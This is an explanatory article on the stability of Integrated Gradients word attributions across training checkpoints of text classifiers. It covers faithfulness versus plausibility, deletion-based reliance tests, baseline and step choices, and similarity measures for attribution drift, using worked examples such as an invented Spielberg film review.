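# Stability of feature attributions across training checkpoints and their relation to causal reliance

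## What attributions, checkpoints and reliance are

Feature attribution methods in machine learning score each part of an input by its contribution to one output of a model. In a text model, the parts are usually words or word fragments called tokens. People mostly compute attributions on a finished model, but they can also compute them on checkpoints, the copies that developers save while a model trains, to see how the scores for a prediction change. These changes help explain the model only to the extent that the scores track what the model relies on.

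*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the example sentence "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". For this sentence, a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, outputs a number that is higher the more positive it rates the sentence. Suppose this number is 4.0 points above its output for a blank input, and an attribution method divides the 4.0 points among the words. The scores below are invented. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

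| Word | Score after epoch 1 | Score after epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg's | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| new | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| film | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| is | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| brilliant | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Each number is an attribution. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the column as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), with one real number for each of the n tokens. Each column here adds up to the output on the sentence minus the output on the blank input. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients (IG), which averages gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one, has it by design. Completeness fixes only the total, so both columns satisfy it even though they attribute the same prediction to the tokens quite differently.

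The two columns come from two checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters from one point in training. Developers may keep one per epoch, as here, or spread them over several kinds of training. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), for example, follows a language model through eight checkpoints from supervised training, one from after training on preferences, and three from reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints only makes sense on the same sentences, so researchers fix a set of reference inputs at the start and score only those each time. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) calls this a probe set and explains that when the inputs are fixed, a change in the scores reflects a change in the model and not in the sample.

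The concept is the human-understandable property that the output number stands for, in this case positive sentiment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a quantity the model computes with, paired with a description that a person can read. The description can fail to match the quantity. In the paper's example, a unit labeled "sports" also carries information about gender, so an attribution may correctly predict how the unit affects the output even though the label is incomplete. Similarly, the epoch 3 classifier's output is called "positive sentiment" but may partly track famous directors.

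### Stability, faithfulness and what makes a review positive

People ask three different things of such a table, often without noticing which one they are asking.

Attribution scores are stable if they stay the same as training proceeds. Comparing the columns shows that the scores in the example are not stable, since "Spielberg's" gains 1.7 points and "brilliant" loses 1.5. This comparison doesn't require changing any words in the sentence. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) ask for this kind of stability between successive checkpoints whose predictions barely differ. They present their measure as a complement to faithfulness tests and causal analysis.

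Faithfulness is whether the scores match what the model causally relies on, and testing it takes an experiment. Suppose someone deletes "Spielberg's" at epoch 3, runs the model again and sees the output fall by 2.1 points, and that deleting only "brilliant" lowers it by 1.6. The scores of 2.2 and 1.5 were then close to the model's actual reliance on these words. If deleting "Spielberg's" had lowered the output by only 0.1 points, the attribution would have been badly wrong, even if every later checkpoint repeated it.

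Whether the highlighted words determine the concept in the world is a question about reviews, not the model. Spielberg's name, for example, does not make a review positive. Wang and Culotta (2020) brought this example into the literature in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, the word would be a determining factor in assigning the label. They compare sentences with similar contexts, such as "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin", which are both positive. In "it's refreshing to see a movie that", the label changes from positive to negative when "rare" replaces "refreshing".

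A model that classifies movie reviews can rely on "Spielberg" even though a director's name is not praise. Wang and Culotta fitted a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, and "spielberg" received a strong positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". This model certainly relies on the name, because deleting one occurrence lowers the sum by exactly the word's weight. A faithful attribution therefore has to highlight "spielberg". A reader who knows that directors' names are not praise will think the explanation is wrong, but the fault is in the model. An attribution that skipped the name and marked only "masterpiece" would look better but would misrepresent what the model relies on.

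The reader's reaction is a judgement of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by how closely the highlighted words resemble those that human annotators marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. They warn that an unfaithful explanation is worse when it is convincing, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's own reasoning.

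A word can matter to the true label to different degrees, which Joshi and colleagues describe with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another fitting word replaced the word. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example that lacks it, and has a different label, would produce the label. "Spielberg" is low on both. In "The differential will not grow", a reply to a sentence about a differential that compounds over time, "not" is highly necessary, because the reply contradicts the sentence only with that word in it. But "not" is far from sufficient, because many sentences that contain it contradict nothing. A high attribution on "not" can therefore be right even though the word doesn't determine the label by itself.

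The same edit, replacing a word in a sentence, can test both necessity and causal reliance. Testing necessity means deciding which label the new sentence deserves, which requires a person or at least some knowledge of the subject. Testing reliance means checking the model's output for the new sentence, which takes one more run of the model. This is one reason reliance is easier to test on a large scale.

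Counting words in the training data measures neither attribution nor reliance. In a large set of IMDB film reviews, *CausalSent* (2025) reports that the word "love" goes with an 18.4% increase in positive labels, against an estimated causal effect of 2.9%. Many uses of the word are neutral or concern something other than the film. In the same reviews, patterns of words such as "excellent" and "fantastic" are strongly associated with the label, yet *UNMASK* (2026) found that interventions on such patterns moved the output of the classifier BERT by only 0.67 percentage points on average. The paper takes this as a sign that the model does not rely on surface cues. But a long review usually contains more than one sign of approval, so a small effect from one pattern may also mean that the others were enough to keep the output nearly the same.

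*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how observing an input differs from intervening on it. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its output is x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is ½. If we observe that x₂ is 1, the expected output rises to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and let x₁ vary as before, the expected output stays at ½. A similar case in text would be a model whose output depends on "Steven" but not on "Spielberg", in reviews where the two words always appear together. An attribution based on observation gives "Spielberg" some of the credit, while one based on intervention gives it none.

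Janzing and colleagues hold that intervention is the right notion. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the right choice depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or to the data, and they present credit risk and biological discovery as cases that call for different choices. Someone asking what a checkpoint relies on wants to be true to the model.

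In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right for effects in the outside world. Causal reliance is a narrower claim about the function inside the computer, which is also what Janzing and colleagues address. The inputs to that function cause its output, whatever caused the inputs. Testing how the output changes when Spielberg's name is removed from the input therefore doesn't require a theory of why critics praise him.

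### What counts as removing a word

Causal reliance is how much the output changes when someone removes or replaces a feature and holds the rest fixed. For a sentence x, a model output f and a group of words S:

reliance on S = f(x) − f(x with the words in S removed)

When a word is removed by deletion or masking, this is the deletion effect. The result depends on how the word is removed, since a text model has no natural way to read a sentence with a gap in it. Sun lists deleting, masking and replacing as the usual options. These can give different effects, and none is more correct than the others. Deletion leaves "new film is brilliant", which is shorter and slightly unnatural English. Masking puts a neutral marker in the gap and keeps the length. Replacement gives a normal sentence, but the effect then depends on the replacement. The effect of "Spielberg's" compared with "Kevin's" may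 differ from its effect compared with the name of a director whom critics dislike.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give an example where the result of the test depends on whether words are deleted or replaced. A model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and an empty input 0.50. An attribution method highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the test keeps those two words and intervenes on all the others. If the others are deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. If the others are instead replaced with words from other texts, the score is 0.61, so the same two words preserve only 39% of the signal in the same model.

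Measured reliance also depends on how many features are removed together. For example, a classifier might add 4.0 points when a review contains at least one word of strong praise. In "a brilliant, superb film", deleting either "brilliant" or "superb" alone changes nothing because the other word remains, but deleting both lowers the score by 4.0 points. Single deletions therefore show no reliance on either word, even though the score depends on at least one of them being present. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence, for instance by removing features singly or by averaging over many groups. A reliance figure is hard to interpret unless these choices are stated.

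An attribution can therefore be faithful under one intervention and unfaithful under another. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. The scores must predict the change in output to within ξ, a condition they call agreement. In the epoch 3 example, with ξ at 0.2, the scores predict drops of 2.2 and 1.5 for the two single deletions. The actual drops are 2.1 and 1.6, so the attribution passes. The same attribution fails if the family also includes deleting both words together and that deletion lowers the output by 2.9, because the scores predict a drop of 3.7.

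Their other condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise the output may change mostly because the text is strange, rather than because a word is missing. A classifier with ordinary training may well not meet this strict requirement for deletion. Basu and Chakraborty's more practical approach is to run more than one intervention and treat any disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. A stated tolerance is one way to provide them.

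### Why anyone follows attributions through training

Accuracy measures how many answers are correct, not which words the model relied on to reach them. Both checkpoints in the table call the review positive. A test set full of positive reviews of Spielberg films would probably not distinguish them, but a sentence like "Spielberg's new film is dull" might.

Researchers have used attributions for years to find this sort of problem in finished models. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied IG to a system that answers questions about images. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, the system correctly answered "very". But the highest attributions were on words like "how" and "bricks", which suggested that the system wasn't relying on "symmetrical". The researchers confirmed this by changing "symmetrical" to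 "spherical" and getting the same answer.

Examining only the final checkpoint can't show when such a habit arose, or whether an earlier checkpoint lacked it. Dhayalkar argues for tracking attributions because fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on one task, can change the evidence a model uses in ways that accuracy does not reveal. Madsen and colleagues write that two separate models with indistinguishable accuracy can also have contradictory attributions for the same input.

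The different scores in the table could be a fault of the attribution method. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Whether this applies to the table depends on what "the same predictions" covers. If two checkpoints give equal outputs on every possible sentence, including every edited one, then every deletion has the same effect in both, and different scores cannot both match those effects. Equal accuracy on a test set is a much weaker condition, because the checkpoints can still differ on sentences outside the test set, such as those an intervention creates.

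Tracking attributions across checkpoints can help in choosing and auditing them. Dhayalkar proposes selecting a checkpoint from the part of training where the scores have settled, and Sengupta and colleagues suggest considering attribution stability when choosing among checkpoints that predict about equally well. An auditor may want to know when a classifier began to use a name, a dialect or a punctuation mark, and settled scores are not enough for that purpose. If epochs 4 and 5 reproduced the epoch 3 column exactly, the attributions would be perfectly stable, but the classifier, if the scores are faithful, would still be relying more on "Spielberg" than on "brilliant".

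## Computing Integrated Gradients for words at each checkpoint

Tracking the scores for the Spielberg review requires a calculation that gives comparable results at every checkpoint. The calculations that take the least compute use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes slightly. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, so the gradient has one entry for each number. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. This method, called gradient×input, needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model per example.

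But the gradient only describes the model very close to the input. Take a model with one feature x, which is 0 when absent and 1 when present, and output f(x) = 1 − exp(−kx). The output rises quickly and then levels off, and it levels off sooner when k is larger. Suppose k is 1, 2 and 5 at three successive checkpoints.

| k | Deletion effect, f(1) − f(0) | Gradient×input at x = 1 | IG with baseline 0 |
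|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.271 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

Removing the feature lowers the output more at each checkpoint, so the model relies on it more as training proceeds. But gradient×input falls by 91%, because the slope at x = 1, k·exp(−k), shrinks. Someone tracking only this score would conclude that the model was relying less on the feature as it trained.

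Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG partly to deal with this kind of saturation. They average the gradient over the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. For the i-th input number, the attribution is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output to explain, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

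IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σⱼ ∂F(x′ + (j/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for j = 1, …, m

With a zero baseline and m = 1, only the gradient at the input itself is left, and the formula turns into gradient×input.

### What the axioms guarantee

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in height between its ends:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

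The saturation example has only one feature, so IG assigns that feature the whole difference, which is also its deletion effect. With two features, IG and deletion can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. IG assigns the full output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. But setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both deletion effects are 1. These effects add up to 2, while complete attributions must add up to 1, so no complete attribution can match both.

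Besides completeness, the 2017 paper states five axioms:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get identical attributions, however differently they compute those outputs.
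- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Gradient×input breaks sensitivity (a) when the output is flat at the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through the network using special rules, break implementation invariance. SHAP satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

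Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which states that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together. Path methods integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. If averages over several paths are also allowed, other methods qualify, including one that gives ½ to each feature in the min example. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The theorem also takes the baseline as given. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that papers should report their baseline and path.

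Implementation invariance is useful for comparing checkpoints because training changes the parameters at every step, even when the function hardly changes. A parameter change that leaves the function the same does not affect IG scores. For text, however, F takes embeddings rather than words as input. The point halfway between the embeddings of a blank and "brilliant" does not correspond to a word, so two checkpoints that give the same output for every possible sentence can still differ there. Their IG scores can then differ even though every deletion has the same effect in both.

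### From a formula to a score for each word

For a sentence and one checkpoint, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Split the sentence into tokens and look up their embeddings at this checkpoint.
2. Choose the output number F.
3. Choose the baseline embeddings.
4. Compute the gradient at m points between the baseline and the sentence, average the gradients, and multiply by the difference between the two ends.
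5. Add up the results over the dimensions of each token's embedding.
6. Add up the scores of tokens that belong to the same word.
7. Compare the total with F(x) − F(x′).

The choices in this list have to stay the same across checkpoints, because otherwise a change in settings will look like a change in the model.

### Which output, and which concept

A classifier usually computes a logit for each class, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. Integrated Gradients can explain the logit or probability of either the predicted class or the gold label (the correct answer in the dataset). If the prediction changes from negative to positive between two checkpoints, explaining the predicted class means comparing evidence for "negative" with evidence for "positive". The gold label stays the same throughout training, and so does the final checkpoint's prediction if one uses it for all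 earlier checkpoints.

A language model's predicted token can change even when its answer doesn't. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, explains the logit of whichever next token the model ranks highest. This works well for a single model, but a later checkpoint might rank "Positive" above "positive", and the explained logit would then belong to a different token.

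A single logit can also mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a word can raise the "positive" logit without making the prediction any more positive. The difference between two logits avoids this. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) use it in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* to study how language models tell a test from real use. They instruct two Phi-3 models to answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and apply IG to the difference between the logits of the two answers. Tokens with positive scores push the model towards "Evaluation", and those with negative scores push it towards "Deployment".

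Probabilities are easier to interpret than logits, but they saturate. When a two-class model's logit difference doubles from 4 to 8, its probability only moves from 0.982 to 0.9997. Attributions of the logit difference can therefore keep growing late in training while attributions of the probability have almost stopped growing. Both are correct for the output they explain, but a study will reach wrong conclusions if it switches between them or compares its drift with that of a study that used the other output.

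The concept can be a class or the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue the text with the harmless word "removed". Explaining that word's logit explains the continuation, but not how the model recognised the toxicity.

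One study built one attribution graph for a toxicity probe's score and another for the next token's logit, using sparse internal features instead of Integrated Gradients. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the generated tokens. Removing the features that appeared only in the token's graph changed every generated token and left the probe score at 101.8. The attributions for "toxicity" may therefore depend heavily on whether toxicity is measured with a probe or from the output.

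IG can also explain the activation of a single internal unit. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) applies IG to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features. According to the paper, the resulting word scores are noisy and often diffuse. In the model of Madsen and colleagues, concept units are part of the network, and each has an activation between 0 and 1 that could serve as F.

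A probe or autoencoder trained at one checkpoint may not suit later ones, a problem that class logits mostly avoid. A probe from epoch 1 reads one direction in the activations, and later training may use that direction for something else. Retraining the probe at every checkpoint keeps its label up to date, but then some of the drift in attributions comes from the probe. It's probably best to keep one probe and measure its accuracy at every checkpoint, because a fall in accuracy shows that its score no longer represents the concept. A unit inside the model trains along with it, but its label can still go out of date.

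### Zero, padding and mask baselines

The usual baselines for text are a zero vector for every token, the embedding of the padding token that fills up short inputs, and the embedding of the mask token that hides a word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. For text they chose the zero vector, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that the zero vector doesn't correspond to any valid input.

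Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared these three and the average embedding on a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is. They removed the highest-scoring words, or kept only those, and measured the change in output on four sets of tweets, film reviews and personal stories. The mask baseline consistently did worst and the other three were about equal, though all the differences were small. The researchers chose the zero baseline, which also gave the outputs closest to zero at most text lengths.

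Madsen and colleagues prefer the mask because their model is trained with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. They argue that zero and padding vectors are out of distribution for ordinary language models. The two results are compatible because RoBERTa is trained with only a small share of the tokens masked at a time, so a fully masked text is also out of distribution for it.

A good baseline for one checkpoint may therefore be a poor one for another. Suppose a classifier gives the review a probability of 0.9 at every checkpoint, while its output on the baseline moves from 0.5 to 0.3. By completeness, the attributions add up to 0.4 at first and to 0.6 later. The total grows by half although the prediction for the review stays the same. The effect of deleting each word may also stay the same, since it doesn't depend on the baseline output. Using the logit difference instead of the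 probability doesn't solve this, because the total still rises, from 2.20 to 3.04.

Dividing each score by the total removes growth that all the words share equally, but the extra 0.2 may go mostly to one word. It's therefore worth recording F(x′) at every checkpoint and repeating the calculation with a second baseline. The zero vector stays the same throughout training, but mask and padding embeddings are parameters that training can change. A study that uses one of these embeddings should specify whether it took the embedding from each checkpoint or kept one from the start.

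The opposite problem occurs when the model gives the same output on the baseline as on the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a unit that stays switched off along the whole path, so every gradient and every IG score is zero. Because the output is the same at both ends, IG has no difference to attribute. The paper treats this as a failure of IG, but the problem is that the chosen baseline is uninformative for this input.

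The baseline also has to handle the prompt template and special tokens. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the template in the baseline but replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one, so the template's tokens get no score and the total is divided between the user's text and the image. Singh and Chaudhary instead use zeros for the whole prompt and, after computing the scores, set those of the instructions to zero. The instructions therefore also vary along the path, and the remaining scores need not add up to the difference in output. Keeping the template in the baseline seems better for comparing checkpoints, because a change in how the model responds to the instructions then can't alter the total unnoticed.

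### Steps, signs and pieces of words

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Aghababaei and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 300 steps.

The same number of steps can give different errors at different checkpoints. In the saturation example, the 2017 formula with 8 steps gives 0.593, 0.761 and 0.715 for the three checkpoints, where the exact values are 0.632, 0.865 and 0.993. From the second checkpoint to the third, the estimate falls while the true attribution rises, because the curve has become steeper near the baseline and evenly spaced points miss the steepest part. With 50 steps, the estimates are 0.626, 0.847 and 0.944, which are in the right order but still too low. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* also uses 8 steps, but with the software library Captum.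 By default, Captum places its points more efficiently and would get this smooth curve almost exactly right, but a real network is much less smooth. The safest choice is to find the checkpoint that needs the most steps and use that number at every checkpoint.

Each token then has one value per embedding dimension, and most studies add these signed values to get the token's score. A token with two dimensions that have values of +0.9 and −0.5 scores 0.4. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which is 1.03 here. The norm is never negative, so a token whose values largely cancel out when added can still rank high. Using the norm also loses completeness.

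Some studies drop the signs later. Dhayalkar takes absolute values before comparing epochs, so a word whose score moves from +0.5 to −0.5 can appear unchanged. In work on hate speech, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, set negative scores to zero, so a word that counts against the label looks the same as one that plays no role. It's best to store the signed scores and transform copies of them.

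RoBERTa's tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three tokens, and Aghababaei and colleagues add the three scores to get one for the whole word, which keeps the total the same. To make their figures readable, they also delete scores with the "wrong" sign and scores below the average. Deleting scores is fine for display but would hide much of the change between two checkpoints.

The last step is the completeness check. Aghababaei and colleagues compute the approximation error

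|Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

for each text. It should be small at every checkpoint, not just the final one. Early in training a model may give nearly the same output for the review and the blank, and the division then makes a tiny error look enormous, so it helps to report the undivided error too. A small error only shows that the integration was accurate. The scores could still be far from the deletion effects, as they are for x₂ in the min example.

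### Using IG on large language models

Recent studies differ in nearly all of these settings:

| Study | Output | Baseline | Steps | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaei and colleagues | Rating of goal-directedness | Zero, special tokens kept | 300 | Signed |
| Singh and Chaudhary | Difference between two answer logits | Zero | 50 | Signed sum |
| Liu and colleagues | Logit of a chosen next token | Zero | 20 | Norm |
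| *Real Images, Worse Judgments* | Logit of the top next token | Padding and a black image, template kept | 8 | Signed sum, then absolute shares |

They also disagree about how well IG works on large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to find the tokens that matter for steering a model's behaviour, and reports that IG was more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, by Datta, Wang and colleagues, finds that IG reliably captures how much each example in a prompt influences the answer, and that some prompt formats work better than others.

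Liu and colleagues found the opposite. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell, for six models on two tasks. IG did far better than random scores, but compared with gradient×input it was clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations, within 0.01 in five, and better in one. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, for example, the score for predicting the last word of a passage was −0.69 for IG and −1.12 for gradient×input, where more negative is better. One might have expected the test to favour IG, because it sets embeddings to zero and IG used a zero baseline.

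The paper traces the problem to the start of the path. When all the embeddings are close to zero, the gradients are large and fall mostly on the first few tokens, whatever they are. This is an effect of attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the beginning of a text. In one example, IG gave high scores to early words and obscured "Columbia", which the paper considers the decisive clue for the prediction "liberal". Unlike the deletion results, this example depends on a judgement of plausibility.

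This is good evidence against using 20 steps from a zero baseline, and weaker evidence against IG in general. Twenty evenly spaced points are least accurate where the gradient changes fastest, which may well be near the baseline in these models, and a more familiar baseline might avoid that region. In contrast, Datta and colleagues found that later examples in the prompt usually scored higher, in agreement with methods that don't use gradients. IG's only win was in translation on Gemma-3 4B, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the best method depends on a model's architecture. A small deletion test on a few checkpoints of the model being studied is probably a better guide than either result.

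Scoring 500 reference inputs at 12 checkpoints takes 6,000 gradient computations with gradient×input and 300,000 with 50-step IG. One compromise is to use gradient×input everywhere and IG on a subset, to check whether falling gradient×input scores only reflect saturation.

Longer outputs multiply the work further, because a language model generates one token at a time and each token has its own attributions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that noise can build up over these steps. Singh and Chaudhary avoid this by requiring a one-word answer, so they have only one logit difference to explain.

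## Measuring how far attributions move between checkpoints

Scoring the Spielberg review at two checkpoints gives two lists of five numbers. To follow hundreds of reviews through training, researchers turn each pair of lists into one number, the drift, which is larger the more the scores have changed. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Compute attributions for the same reference inputs at both checkpoints, with the same settings.
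2. Normalise each list by dividing it by the sum of its absolute scores, so that a general rise in the scores doesn't count as a change.
3. Compare the two lists for each input with a similarity measure, and subtract the similarity from 1.
4. Separate the inputs whose prediction changed from the others.
5. Average the drift within each group.

The choice of similarity measure can decide the result. Between epochs 1 and 3, the score of "Spielberg's" rose from 0.5 to 2.2, the score of "brilliant" fell from 3.0 to 1.5, and the other three words barely moved. Common measures give very different figures for this one change:

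| Measure | Similarity | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the top two words | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overlap of the top word | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks and correlates the ranks. Here only two neighbouring words swapped ranks, so the drift is small. Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists word by word, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each list's average from its scores. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring words that the two lists have in common.

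Step 2 does not affect any of these measures, because dividing a list by a positive number changes neither its ranks nor its direction. It does affect measures that subtract one list from the other. After normalising, "brilliant" has 75% of the total at epoch 1 and 37.5% at epoch 3. Adding up the absolute differences for all the words and halving the sum gives 0.425, which means 42.5% of the attribution moved from some words to others. This is probably the easiest of the figures to interpret.

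### What each measure misses

Rank correlation gives a swap between two unimportant words as much weight as a swap between the top two. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with two lists of attribution scores for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". In the first list, "great" scores 1.00 and the other words score 0.01 to 0.06 in rising order. In the second, "great" scores 0.80 and the other words have the same small scores in reverse. "Great" scores far higher than the other words in both lists, and their Pearson correlation is 0.99, but their Kendall rank correlation is −0.43. Kendall's correlation is the number of word pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The Spearman correlation is −0.25, which would mean a drift of 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 if drift is one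 minus the correlation.

Jukić and colleagues compared two attribution methods on one model, but the same arithmetic applies to one method at two checkpoints. Most words in a long review have scores near zero, so changes in their ranks may be mostly noise.

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead, partly because it showed more agreement between methods on real data. For DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, for example, IG and a related method, Grad-SHAP, had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 and a Pearson correlation of 0.55. This is weak support, and a weaker argument than the Rashomon example, because the two measures have different scales. In normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.37, so the difference in scale would account for most of the gap.

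Pearson correlation and cosine similarity have the opposite weakness. One large score can hide changes in all the others. Suppose "brilliant" stays at 3.0 while "Spielberg's" rises from 0 to 0.5, and the other words stay at 0. The cosine similarity is still 0.986, so an auditor relying on it would hardly notice that the classifier had started to use directors' names.

Comparing only the top k words removes the noise from unimportant ones, but the result then depends on k, as the table shows. A fixed k also suits some sentences better than others. In a six-word sentence, any two top-five lists share at least four words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) argues against using rank correlation as an off-the-shelf test of explanations. It points to evidence that attribution methods still disagree widely when k varies with sentence length. Noise among unimportant words therefore can't explain all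 the low correlations between methods, and it may not explain all the drift between checkpoints.

Top-k overlap also ignores the order within the top k. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations disagree. Different top features counted as disagreement for 21 of them, different signs for 19, a different order among the top features for 18, and a different order between particular features of interest for 16. The paper turns these answers into measures:

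- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features that also have the same rank.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features that also have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.
- Pairwise rank agreement takes a chosen set of features and gives the share of pairs that are in the same order in both lists.

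For the Spielberg review with k = 2, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, but rank agreement is 0 because the top two words swapped places. Pairwise rank agreement is useful for checking a specific suspicion, such as that directors' names are coming to rank above words of praise.

Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not directly comparable. This objection mostly does not apply when one method explains the same output at two checkpoints, because the scores are in the same units. That is a reason to report at least one measure that uses the sizes of the scores.

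Attribution signs need separate attention because many studies drop them. Suppose a three-word input has scores (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) at one checkpoint and (−0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at the next. The first word switches from supporting the output to opposing it, and the second does the reverse. The absolute values are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at both checkpoints, so Spearman, Pearson and cosine all give a drift of 0 when computed on them. Feature agreement is also 1 for any k, because Krishna and colleagues choose the top features by absolute score. With the signs kept, the Spearman correlation is −1 and the drift is 2, the highest possible value. Sign agreement for k = 2 is 0.

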